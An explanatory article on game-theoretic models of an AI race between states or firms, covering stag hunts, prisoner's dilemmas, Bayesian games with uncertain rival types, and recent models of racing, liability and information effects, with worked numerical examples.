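# Uncertainty about rivals' preferences and the stability of restraint in an AI race

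## Racing, pausing and not knowing what the rival wants

An AI race is a contest between states, or between companies, to be first to develop more powerful artificial intelligence. A government that hurries has less time to test its systems, and if those systems can cause a catastrophe, they endanger everyone, including the governments that took more care. Rivals may therefore all prefer that none of them hurry. They may still hurry, because no government can directly observe whether another shares that preference or would press on whatever the risk.

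Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Since about 1960, game theorists have studied the problem of not knowing what a rival wants, mostly with bombs and armies in mind. Their tools carry over to AI with little change, and a small example shows how they work.

### Two states, two choices

Take two states, each of which must choose between two courses without seeing the other's choice. To *pause* is to hold back from dangerous AI development. To *race* is to go on at speed and accept a higher risk of catastrophe. That allows four outcomes, and a number, the payoff, records how good each one is for a state:

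- Both pause: 10 to each. Nobody gets ahead, and nobody runs the extra risk.
- It races while the rival pauses: 9. The state gains a lead, but the risk of catastrophe costs it slightly more than the lead is worth.
- Both race: 1 to each. The risk is higher still, and neither has a lead to show for it.
- It pauses while the rival races: −8. The rival may win a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it impose its will on others lastingly. The paused state also still lives with the chance that the rival's systems go wrong.

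These numbers and the calculations below that use them are illustrative and don't come from any source. Payoffs of this kind can also be used to value gambles, so an even chance of 10 or −8 is worth their average, 1.

A state's *best response* is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the rival does. If the rival pauses, pausing brings 10 and racing brings 9, so the best response is to pause. If the rival races, pausing brings −8 and racing brings 1, so the best response is to race. A *Nash equilibrium*, after the mathematician John Nash, is a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other, so that neither state gains by changing its own choice alone. The example has two of them, one in which both pause and one in which both race. (There is also an equilibrium in which each state picks at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent. It is fragile, since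 the slightest shift in either side's expectations tips both towards pausing or towards racing.)

Both states much prefer a mutual pause, which gives each a payoff of 10, to a mutual race, which gives each 1. They can still end up racing, because a state that expects its rival to race does best by racing too. If both expect this, both race and so confirm each other's expectations, even though each would have paused if it had been sure the other would.

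Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a story of Rousseau's that the political scientist Robert Jervis applied to states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he eats rabbit and the others go hungry. All the hunters like stag best, but each will stay only if he thinks the others will. In Jervis's version, states most prefer mutual disarmament, then being armed while others are not, then an arms competition, and last being disarmed while others are armed. The payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and −8 follow the same order.

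### What changes when the numbers change

A small change in payoffs can turn the stag hunt into a less hopeful game, the *prisoner's dilemma*. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 9 to 12, the value of the lead to a state now outweighs the danger, and racing is the best response to a pausing rival as well as to a racing one. Both states race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 10 they would get from a mutual pause. As Jervis noted, a state in the prisoner's dilemma has offensive as well as defensive incentives to abandon the others. A state in the stag hunt races only out of fear, so reassurance can persuade it to pause. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, reassurance changes nothing, because a state that feels sure its rival will pause still does better by racing.

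Suppose the 12 stays the same but the payoff when both race falls from 1 to −20, because disaster is then very likely. A state still wants to race against a pausing rival, but against a racing rival it does better to pause and take −8 than to race and take −20. This game is called *chicken*, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. In each of the two equilibria where neither state randomizes, one state races and the other pauses. Each state would like to be the one that races, and the danger is that both insist. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), a survey of the theory of conflict, gives an example from the 1750s, when the French and British governments sent expeditions and built forts in the disputed Ohio River Valley to claim it. On the account the survey follows, neither government wanted a war, but local commanders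 clashed, neither side found it could back down, and war broke out.

| What the two states do | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | −20 |
| It pauses, the rival races | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Best response to a pausing rival | pause | race | race |
| Best response to a racing rival | race | race | pause |

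The mutual pause is an equilibrium only in the stag hunt. Which of the three games a real AI race resembles depends on how governments judge the danger and the prize, and two governments may judge them differently. One state may have stag-hunt payoffs while its rival has prisoner's dilemma payoffs. The rival will then race whatever the first state does, so the first state, though it would prefer a mutual pause, must race too or take −8. If it knows its rival's payoffs, it will race. The choice is harder if it does not know them.

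### Harsanyi's lottery

For a long time, game theory had no good way to treat players who do not know one another's aims. Theorists had regarded the problem as insurmountable, according to the Nobel Prize's 1994 *Award ceremony speech*. John Harsanyi shared that year's economics prize for solving it.

The obstacle is an infinite regress. What state A should do depends on what it thinks B's payoffs are. It also depends on what A thinks B thinks A's payoffs are, since that will govern what B does, and on what A thinks B thinks A thinks about B, and so on without end. If each of these opinions is a probability, the analyst has to handle probabilities about probabilities about probabilities. Harsanyi (1967) observed in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* that any such model will be extremely complicated and cumbersome.

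Harsanyi dealt with the regress by modelling each state's uncertainty about the other as a lottery. Before the game starts, chance picks a *type* for each state, which covers all its private characteristics, including what it values, fears and believes. Both states know the odds, but each sees only its own type. In a second version, chance draws each player from a large population of possible players, mixed in known proportions. The lottery is a fiction, but it lets us treat the situation like a card game in which everyone knows what is in the deck and nobody sees another player's hand. Anyone who knows the odds can work out what each type of each player should think about the other, so the regress is no longer a problem.

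The device covers more than ignorance of what a rival values. Harsanyi distinguished three things a player might not know: the physical results of a choice, how much someone values those results, and which choices are open to him. In an AI race these would be how dangerous the technology is, how badly a government wants supremacy, and whether it has the computing power to race at all. Harsanyi showed that an analyst can express all three as ignorance about payoffs. If a rival might be unable to race, for instance, the analyst can include a possible type of that rival whose payoff from racing is so low that it would never race.

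In most of the work Harsanyi assumed that the players' opinions are consistent, meaning that all of them could have come from one probability distribution that every player knows. A card player can work out the odds from the deck, but governments have no record of how often a great power turns out to be reckless about advanced AI, and two governments may start from quite different guesses. Harsanyi extended the theory to inconsistent opinions, but the standard models still assume consistency, so their results hold for states that at least agree on the odds.

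A game built this way is a *Bayesian game*, named after Thomas Bayes, whose rule describes how to revise a probability given new information. *Bayesian Games* (Endriss, 2024) lists its five ingredients: the players, their possible actions, their possible types, the probabilities of those types, and the payoffs. A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* is a plan of action for every type of every player, such that no type gains by changing its own plan, given its beliefs about the others. The plan has to cover even the types that chance did not pick, because the rival cannot tell which type it is facing and has to consider what each would do.

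### A case with two types

Three types matter most below. A *cautious* type prefers to pause even if its rival races. A *conditional* type prefers to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races, as both states do in the stag hunt above. An *undeterrable* type prefers to race whatever its rival does, like a player in the prisoner's dilemma. Economists call this a dominant strategy type.

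This example leaves out the cautious type for now. Each state is independently conditional with probability 95% or undeterrable with probability 5%. The conditional type has the payoffs 10, 9, 1 and −8, while the undeterrable type gets 12 for racing alone. The undeterrable type races whatever its rival does, so the only open question is what the conditional type does.

If conditional types pause, a conditional state faces a rival that pauses with a probability of 95% and races with a probability of 5%. Its expected payoff is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−8) = 9.1 from pausing and 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 1 = 8.6 from racing. Pausing is better, and the same holds for the other state, so it is an equilibrium for conditional types to pause. Both states pause about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), but a conditional state that meets an undeterrable one gets −8.

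If the undeterrable type is four times as common, at 20%, the conditional state expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−8) = 6.4 from pausing and 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4 from racing, so it prefers to race. The rival's conditional type can do the same calculation, so it will race too, and each state is then certain that its rival will race. In the only equilibrium, every type races.

In 64% of such encounters (0.8 × 0.8) both states are conditional. Both wanted the mutual pause, and either would have kept to it if it had known the other's type. Each ends up with 1 instead of 10, though neither has miscalculated. Everybody racing was also an equilibrium at 5%, and in the original example, where there was no doubt about types. The extra doubt only removes the better equilibrium, in which conditional states pause.

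### Where the worry came from

Harsanyi's leading example in 1967 was a pair of firms competing on price, but he was also a consultant to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1966 to 1968, according to the encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John Charles*. His paper had reached the journal before that, in June 1965. The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler did related work under contract to the same agency. According to the synopsis of their book at the bookseller Blackwell's, they began with the problem of gradual disarmament, in which neither side could tell what an agreement would be worth to it because it was unsure of the other's arsenal and weapons production.

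Schelling analysed the fear that drives such games before Harsanyi developed the mathematics. In a chapter on surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both men would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or may think the householder expects him to shoot, and either may fire in self-defence. Schelling asked whether rational calculation could produce this compounding of fears, or whether it requires nervousness.

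Schelling faced the same regress of beliefs about beliefs that Harsanyi later resolved. He first tried assigning a probability to each round of "he thinks I think", but dropped the approach because each probability was a separate guess. Instead he gave each side a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, and assumed that both sides knew both chances. He left open what the chance stood for. It could be irrationality, an accident, or the possibility that the player "really" prefers a surprise attack. A player with that preference is very nearly the undeterrable type.

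Schelling's payoffs form a stag hunt: 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 if both attack and −0.5 for the victim of a surprise. With a 20% chance of irrational attack on each side, peace is the better choice, at 0.64 against 0.4 for attacking. The states in the AI example could not keep their pause at 20%, because the mutual pause, at 10, is only just better than racing alone, at 9, whereas peace is worth twice as much as a successful attack to Schelling's players. If the chance is 80% on each side, Schelling's players both attack. They also both attack if it is 80% for one and 20% for the other, since the safer player must forestall the dangerous one, and the dangerous one expects this and attacks too.

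Schelling was looking for a gradual build-up of fear, but this model did not produce one. If the original chances of attack are high enough to make either side attack, both do. If they are too low, neither side has reason to fear anything beyond them. He found the build-up only after changing the model so that each side's chance of attacking rises with its fear. Nervous people then frighten each other in steps, and so do two governments with imperfect warning systems. A government that grows more afraid sets its system to react to weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber and launch by accident. Its rival then has more to fear and adjusts its own system in turn.

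Eighteen years later, Jervis listed reasons why a hunter might suspect a companion of leaving the stag: the other might not understand the situation, might not control himself at the sight of a rabbit, or might distrust some third hunter. He saw two further problems between states. The first is that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state that is content today may not be content later. The second is the *security dilemma*, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies.

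In a 1903 memorandum, the British army considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. It ranked three outcomes, in which Britain built alone, Russia built alone, or both built. The army favored building because that was better for Britain than letting Russia build alone. Jervis pointed out that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, which strongly biased the analysis. Without that outcome, a stag hunt can't be distinguished from a prisoner's dilemma, because the two differ only in whether a state prefers mutual restraint to building alone.

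He thought the loss from being exploited, which is −8 in the AI example, mattered most. When American officials argued over a crash programme to develop the hydrogen bomb, its opponents believed the country had enough of a margin to survive a Russian lead. Its advocates answered: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The two camps disagreed about how large this loss would be. If the opponents were right, the United States could risk waiting to see what the Russians did.

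### Blunder or calculation

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) presents Jervis as holding that a spiral of this kind requires somebody to make a mistake, quoting him as writing that if the spiral theory is correct, this is partly because "the actors do not understand it or follow its prescriptions". The page number given for the quotation cannot belong to Jervis's 1978 article, so the line must come from another of his works. The 1978 article is less one-sided, and says that once hunters start to voice their suspicions of one another, it becomes *more* rational for each to leave his post. In *Three Types of Spirals*, the political scientist Van Evera complained that Jervis had never properly set out the elements of a spiral, and identified a kind in which states take their defensive measures deliberately and knowingly.

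Baliga and Sjöström grant that there is a good argument for explaining racing by misunderstanding. If both states know that they are in a stag hunt, and each knows that the other knows, then both prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, and it is hard to see why rational governments could not both hold back. If they race anyway, something must have interfered, and a blunder is an obvious candidate.

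Doubt about a rival's type can also cause a race, even when neither state makes a mistake. The two conditional states in the 20% case reasoned correctly from what they knew and still raced. That case required undeterrable states to be fairly common, but Baliga and Sjöström showed that, under some conditions, rational states are certain to enter an arms race even when each thinks it extremely unlikely that the other is undeterrable.

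A rival's type is hard to identify, even long afterwards. The outbreak of war in 1914 is a standard example of states attacking out of fear of being attacked first. But in their later survey, Baliga and Sjöström note that the historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany had aggressive aims of territorial and commercial expansion in both world wars, and that the debate he started shows how hard it is to discern true motives. A government deciding whether to pause would have to make the same judgement about a current rival quickly, without the decades of hindsight that historians had.

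In a passage that the survey quotes, Hobbes wrote that "though the wicked were fewer than the righteous, yet because we cannot distinguish them", even the most honest people are obliged to suspect others and to forestall them. Similarly, even if nearly every type of state wants mutual restraint in AI, the few types that do not might spoil it for the rest.

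## What makes a rival cautious, conditional or undeterrable

In the examples so far, a state was undeterrable because its payoff for racing alone was 12 instead of 9. Real governments differ in how much they want supremacy, how bad they think a catastrophe would be, how likely they think it is, and how close they think the race is. From these quantities we can work out which combinations make a state cautious, conditional or undeterrable, and how reckless it has to be before nothing its rival does will stop it racing.

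### A price on catastrophe

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, model two states that choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant work. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Four quantities decide what a state does:

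- The *capability gap* (Δ) is how far one state leads the other in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 when they are level.
- The *winner's advantage* (W) is how much a state loses if its rival wins safely. At 0 it makes no difference who wins, and at 1 the winner takes everything.
- The *cost of uncontrolled AI* (C) is how bad it would be for superintelligence to escape human control, on a scale where a safe win counts as 1.
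- *Technological uncertainty* (σ) is how much room there is for luck. When it is small, a slight lead almost guarantees victory.

A safe win is worth 1 to a state, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C whoever causes it. The paper describes σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its equations one of the two states always wins, so σ affects only which one wins.

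A state that pauses takes every precaution, which removes the risk of catastrophe but slows its progress. A state that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if its own system arrives first. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. It lies between median forecasts of about 5% for human extinction and 31% for a bad or extremely bad outcome in an older survey.

If both states pause in this model, one of them still wins, and does so safely. Two level states each have a 50% chance of winning. If only one of them races, its chance rises to 82% when σ is 0.1, or 68% when σ is 0.2.

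The payoffs form a stag hunt when the states are level, the winner takes everything (W = 1), σ is 0.1 and C is 5. If the rival pauses, pausing as well gives an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. Racing wins 82% of the time, but each win is worth only 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, so racing is worth about 0.08. If the rival races, racing is worth −0.33 and pausing −0.43, because a state that pauses usually loses to its rival and still faces the risk the rival creates.

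Solving for the value of C at which a state is indifferent gives two limits. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, which is one half if they are level, and let B = 0.15 ÷ σ, which measures the head start that racing buys. Then a state prefers

- to pause beside a *pausing* rival if C is at least (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1;
- to pause against a *racing* rival if C is at least (0.85 × W ÷ 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

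Comparing C with these limits for each state gives four outcomes, or "worlds". In *Safe Harmony*, C is so high that a mutual pause is the only stable outcome. In *Preemption*, both states race. This happens most easily when they are nearly level, because a little corner-cutting then decides the contest. *Trust* is the stag hunt. In *Subversion*, a leader with a comfortable margin pauses while the laggard races, because the laggard sees a small chance of overtaking a careful rival.

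### When each state knows only its own price

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C and treat it as a fact about the world. They leave the case where states hold different beliefs about C to future work. The calculations in the rest of this subsection extend their formulas and are not their results.

Each state knows its own value of C but can only guess its rival's. A state is undeterrable if its C is below both limits, conditional if its C is between them, and cautious if its C is above both. If C is not negative, no state in this model has the preferences of a player in a game of chicken.

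| Situation | Undeterrable if C is below | Cautious if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Level states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Level states, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Level states, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| A state 0.2 ahead, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | no such value | 1.4 |
| A state 0.2 behind, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

A state can be undeterrable even if it thinks catastrophe much worse than defeat. For example, a level state with C = 1.5 in the first row values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and catastrophe at −1.5. It still races, because it will accept a 15% risk of catastrophe to raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

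A state's position matters as much as its values. A state with C = 2 is cautious if it is 0.2 ahead, which gives it an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and undeterrable if it is 0.2 behind. A government that judges its rival's type from ideology or temperament alone could therefore badly misjudge it. Conditional states also differ in their tolerance, the highest probability of the rival racing at which they still pause. Tolerance rises from 0 at the lower limit of the conditional range to 1 at the upper limit.

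Roussel and colleagues do not estimate C or σ for any real government, but they argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that year. This is weak evidence about C. Many people take the danger seriously, but a government can do so too, and even found a safety institute, and still rank the danger below the prize.

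### Four meanings of "irrational"

People often call a rival that would race regardless "irrational". They may mean that it does not care about catastrophe, that it does not believe in the risk, that it dreads the rival's victory above all, or that it cannot make decisions properly. These call for different responses. All but the last are compatible with perfectly consistent choices, and the model shows how each of those leads to racing. (These calculations, too, go beyond what the authors did.)

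Indifference to catastrophe, meaning a low C, can come from a leader's personal stake in winning. A reader commenting on the 2026 forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that for an individual decision-maker, building superintelligence quickly could mean living more or less for ever instead of dying of old age. Such a prize lowers C, because C is measured against the value of winning. Evidence about the risk has only a little effect on a state like this, and it has that effect because a catastrophe would also destroy the prize. With C = 0, a level state in the first row of the table would pause when its rival pauses only if it put the risk from racing at 39% or more.

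Disbelief in the risk can make a state undeterrable without any change in its values. A state with C = 5 is conditional if it believes the risk is 15%. If it believes the risk is only 5%, while racing gives the same head start, the limits rise to 6.8 and 32, and the state becomes undeterrable. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a 2020 survey found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Evidence such as test results, accidents or research that the doubters themselves trust could change disbelief most directly.

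A state that is extremely afraid of a rival's victory has a high W. The paper's analysis stops at W = 1, but a state could see defeat as far worse than missing the prize. With W = 3, defeat is worth −2, and the limits for level states become 6.8 and 28.6. A state with C = 5 is again undeterrable, even though it still thinks catastrophe (−5) is much worse than defeat (−2). The lower limit is the same 6.8 as for the disbeliever, because it depends on W divided by the believed risk. An observer who saw both states race against a pausing rival could not tell from that alone which one feared defeat and which one doubted the risk.

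Evidence could reduce this fear too, but it would have to be about the rival's aims and what a victory would bring. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that advocates of racing may overestimate the gains. A government that came to agree would have a lower W and might turn from undeterrable to conditional.

Faulty decision-making doesn't correspond to any value of C or W. A government may want a pause, believe in the risk and still race, because an agency acts on its own or because a party facing an election cares more about the next two years. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such domestic contests. Schelling's model is closer to this case because its players have a fixed chance of attacking when they should not. If the fault lies in how a government turns evidence into decisions, more evidence about AI will not help much,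 but better procedures might. To a rival, though, a government that races by mistake 5% of the time is as dangerous as one that has a 5% chance of being undeterrable.

### Racing towards an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows how two states can also race into a disaster that both expect, even with none of these four faults.

Two states are close to being able to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across cognitive work. The first to deploy, the leader, bears a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader wins a prize V. Otherwise the system causes global ruin, and each state loses D. The follower does not bear the cost I and, in the winner-takes-all case, wins nothing, but it also loses D if ruin occurs. The leader therefore expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower expects −(1 − π)D.

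The ruin term is the same in both expressions, so it cancels when a state compares them. Leading is better than following whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose, for illustration, that the system is safe with probability 85%, and that I is 1, V is 3 and D is 20. The leader expects 2.55 − 3 − 1 = −1.45, and the follower expects −3. A state that thinks it must either lead or follow will therefore deploy, even though it expects a loss. If D doubles to 40, the leader expects −4.45 and the follower −6, so leading is still better by 1.55. With D at 20, deployment has a positive expected payoff only if V is above about 4.7, but a state will deploy to get ahead of its rival once V passes about 1.2. Tan calls the range between these two values the *suicide region*. It grows with D, because a larger D raises the upper value but not the lower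 one.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that refrains from striking first survives. The harm from failure therefore counts only against striking, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

The result depends heavily on the follower's payoff of −3, which assumes that the rival will deploy at once if the state does not. Tan says the model covers a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. The model leaves out the outcome in which neither state deploys. If each state gets 0 in that case, and each is equally likely to be first if both rush, which is worth −2.2, then the payoffs have the order of a stag hunt: 0 for mutual waiting, −1.45 for deploying alone, −2.2 for a mutual rush and −3 for waiting while the rival deploys.

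In that game, doubling the size of the catastrophe, D, raises the loss from deploying against a waiting rival from 1.45 to 4.45, while the gain from rushing against a rushing rival stays the same. A state that thinks its rival might hold back therefore has more reason to wait when the catastrophe would be larger. Tan's conclusion that catastrophe fails to deter holds for states that are already sure their rivals won't wait.

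Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the more advanced firm's technology passes a safety threshold. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level at the threshold cannot sustain permanent restraint. When the hazard is high, perpetual racing is not an equilibrium, according to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

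Tan also assumes that the risk is the same whoever deploys. If a state instead believes its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's, the gain from leading grows by D times the difference in safety, which Tan calls the saviour premium. With safety of 85% against 80%, the premium is 1 when D is 20 and 2 when D is 40, so here a larger catastrophe makes the state hurry more. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of several heads of AI companies, who justify their own speed by their rivals' carelessness. If a state thought its rival was the more careful of the two, a larger D would hold it back.

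Since the shared cost cancels, Tan proposes a liability that falls only on the leader. The leader would post money in advance, through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account, and lose it if it deployed without independent safety certification. It has to pay in advance because nobody would be left to collect after an extinction. By Tan's formulas, a liability of D would close the suicide region. Tan recommends 2D, because a planner who cared about both states would count the ruin twice, and in the example this would delay deployment until V reached 8.2. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that smaller sums would still narrow the region. The scheme also needs an authority able to hold the money, and two rival great powers have no such authority above them.

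The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the follower a share of about 43% would delay deployment as much as the liability of 2D, and with an equal split neither side has a reason to rush. Tan expects accidents short of extinction to change little by themselves, since they only raise both sides' estimate of D, which cancels out. An accident could matter more among states that still think restraint is possible, especially if it convinces one that had doubted the danger.

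### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma often assume different payoffs. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models a race that may or may not be one. Two countries develop AGI at either a baseline or an accelerated pace, and one of them is certain to succeed. The first to do so receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. When only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance x, less than one half, of being first.

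Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from one half to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If this exceeds c, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, the game is a stag hunt, which the RAND authors call a coordination game. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, for example, accelerating alone is worth 2.4, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is 2 and a stag hunt if c is 3.

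The authors think A might be large because of influence over technical standards, new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage. In a second version of the model, progress towards AGI also brings returns along the way, and AGI may arrive in any round. Restraint is easier to sustain if steady development brings higher returns in the meantime than accelerating alone, and if AGI is probably a long way off. A country's type therefore also depends on how soon it expects AGI, since a country that expects it next year has less to gain from the interim returns.

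Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a race to superintelligence would risk both loss of control and war between great powers, and that these dangers are large enough to make each state prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. They call the resulting game a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as a stag hunt. They add that the analysis holds even if states prefer restraint only mildly. The same outcomes are stable in that case, but doubt about the rival can easily lead a state to abandon restraint, as in the 20% case of the previous section.

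Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2024 essay that being months behind on AGI could mean being left behind permanently, which would make any arms-control agreement very unstable. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes this argument and answers it with a model. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it alone, that side either wins or loses control of it, which means doom. Building alone is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of losing control is low enough. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that probability must be below 10%.

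How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect that calculation, because a state cannot lose to a rival that pauses if pausing means building nothing. Fear of losing can make a state in this model quick to race when it doubts its rival, but it cannot make the state undeterrable. In Roussel and colleagues' model it can, because a pause only slows the race and a pausing rival still wins half the time. Whether Aschenbrenner's worry makes restraint impossible or only fragile therefore depends on whether a pause would stop the rival or just slow it.

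The models also differ on whether cautious states can exist. In the RAND model, a country always does better to accelerate against an accelerating rival, because the rival has already brought about the cost c and a second racer adds nothing to it. The same is true in the forum post unless doom is certain. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a pausing state can still win the race, and would then win safely, so pausing against a racing rival slightly reduces the danger. A state that minds catastrophe enough will pause. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. They also assume that both countries see the benefits and risks identically, and leave incomplete information to later work.

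Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to treating the rival's choice as fixed, because they think one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. This effect could not matter in a prisoner's dilemma, where the opponent races anyway. Against a conditional rival, however, the first country may be causing the race it fears.

### When it helps to know a rival's strength

A state may be unsure how strong its rival is as well as what its rival wants. The conditional states in the 20% case could have paused if they had seen each other's types, but learning a rival's strength can make a race calmer or more dangerous, depending on what a state learns.

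In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in a journal in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that giving teams more information often raises the risk of disaster. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random from a known range and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety always wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. A team's *enmity* is how much it minds another team's success. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

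"Racing to the Precipice" compares three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. For two teams with enmity 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, its formulas put the probability of disaster at 0% if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to compensate, but this causes a disaster only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, two teams that discover they are close both cut corners, even if both are strong. The paper calls this "the curse of too much information".

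The authors note an exception to the curse. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, public information lowers the probability of disaster to 42%, from 56% with private information.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found a larger exception by letting luck affect who wins, instead of assuming that the best performer always does. The role of luck depends on a parameter called *decisiveness*, which is the inverse of σ in the model above. When decisiveness is high, a tiny lead settles the race, and public information is more dangerous than private information, provided that enmity is high and the range of capabilities is wide enough. When decisiveness is lower, private information is more dangerous. In the case they plot, the switch comes at a decisiveness of about 6, or a σ of about 0.17. As luck matters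 more, cutting corners gains less, and two states that know they are close quickly become more careful, while a state that privately knows it is weak keeps taking risks for longer. They agree with Armstrong and colleagues that the race is never more dangerous when states don't know even their own capability, though few real governments are that ignorant.

Past races illustrate the model. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The American air force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 and found that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information would have shown this large gap and might have calmed the race. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, instead sped up the space race by publicly revealing that the two rivals were close, and the United States launched its own satellite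 four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals, not knowing how far it had got, did not race to match it. These cases were chosen to fit the model's categories, so they show that its mechanisms are plausible but do not test how often they operate.

Secrecy also threatens lasting restraint, because a state that can hide its progress can cheat. These one-off models can't capture that effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms adjust their speed over time, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while the rival is far from deployment and to set off a sprint when the rival gets close.

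Knowing a rival's strength also gives some information about its type. In the table above, with C = 2, a state that falls behind becomes undeterrable, so a leader that learns its rival is lagging has reason to trust it less. But counting a rival's chips doesn't reveal its C.

A state's type can also shift as a technology becomes better understood. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing fission results. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in decisiveness, after which the United States spent heavily on speed. If the path to superintelligence becomes clearer in the same way, σ will fall. In the table, a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 turns a level state with C = 3 from cautious to conditional,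 and one with C = 1 from conditional to undeterrable, though only their view of how the race works has changed.

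## How probable an undeterrable rival must be to end a pause

In the running example, a conditional state pauses when its rival has a 5% chance of being undeterrable and races when that chance is 20%. The probability at which it switches lies between the two, and is easy to find if every state is either undeterrable or conditional and all conditional states have the same payoffs.

### The tolerance of a conditional state

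Let p be the probability that the rival races. If the conditional state pauses, its expected payoff is 10 × (1 − p) − 8 × p, or 10 − 18p. If it races, its expected payoff is 9 × (1 − p) + 1 × p, or 9 − 8p. Pausing is better when p is below 10% and racing is better when p is above 10%, so the state's tolerance is 10%.

Only two differences between payoffs matter here. If the rival pauses, a state gains 1 by pausing too (10 instead of 9). If the rival races, a state loses 9 by pausing (−8 instead of 1). Then

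tolerance = gain ÷ (gain + loss) = 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%.

Pausing gains 1 if the rival also pauses and loses 9 if the rival races, so it is worthwhile only if the rival is at least nine times as likely to pause as to race.

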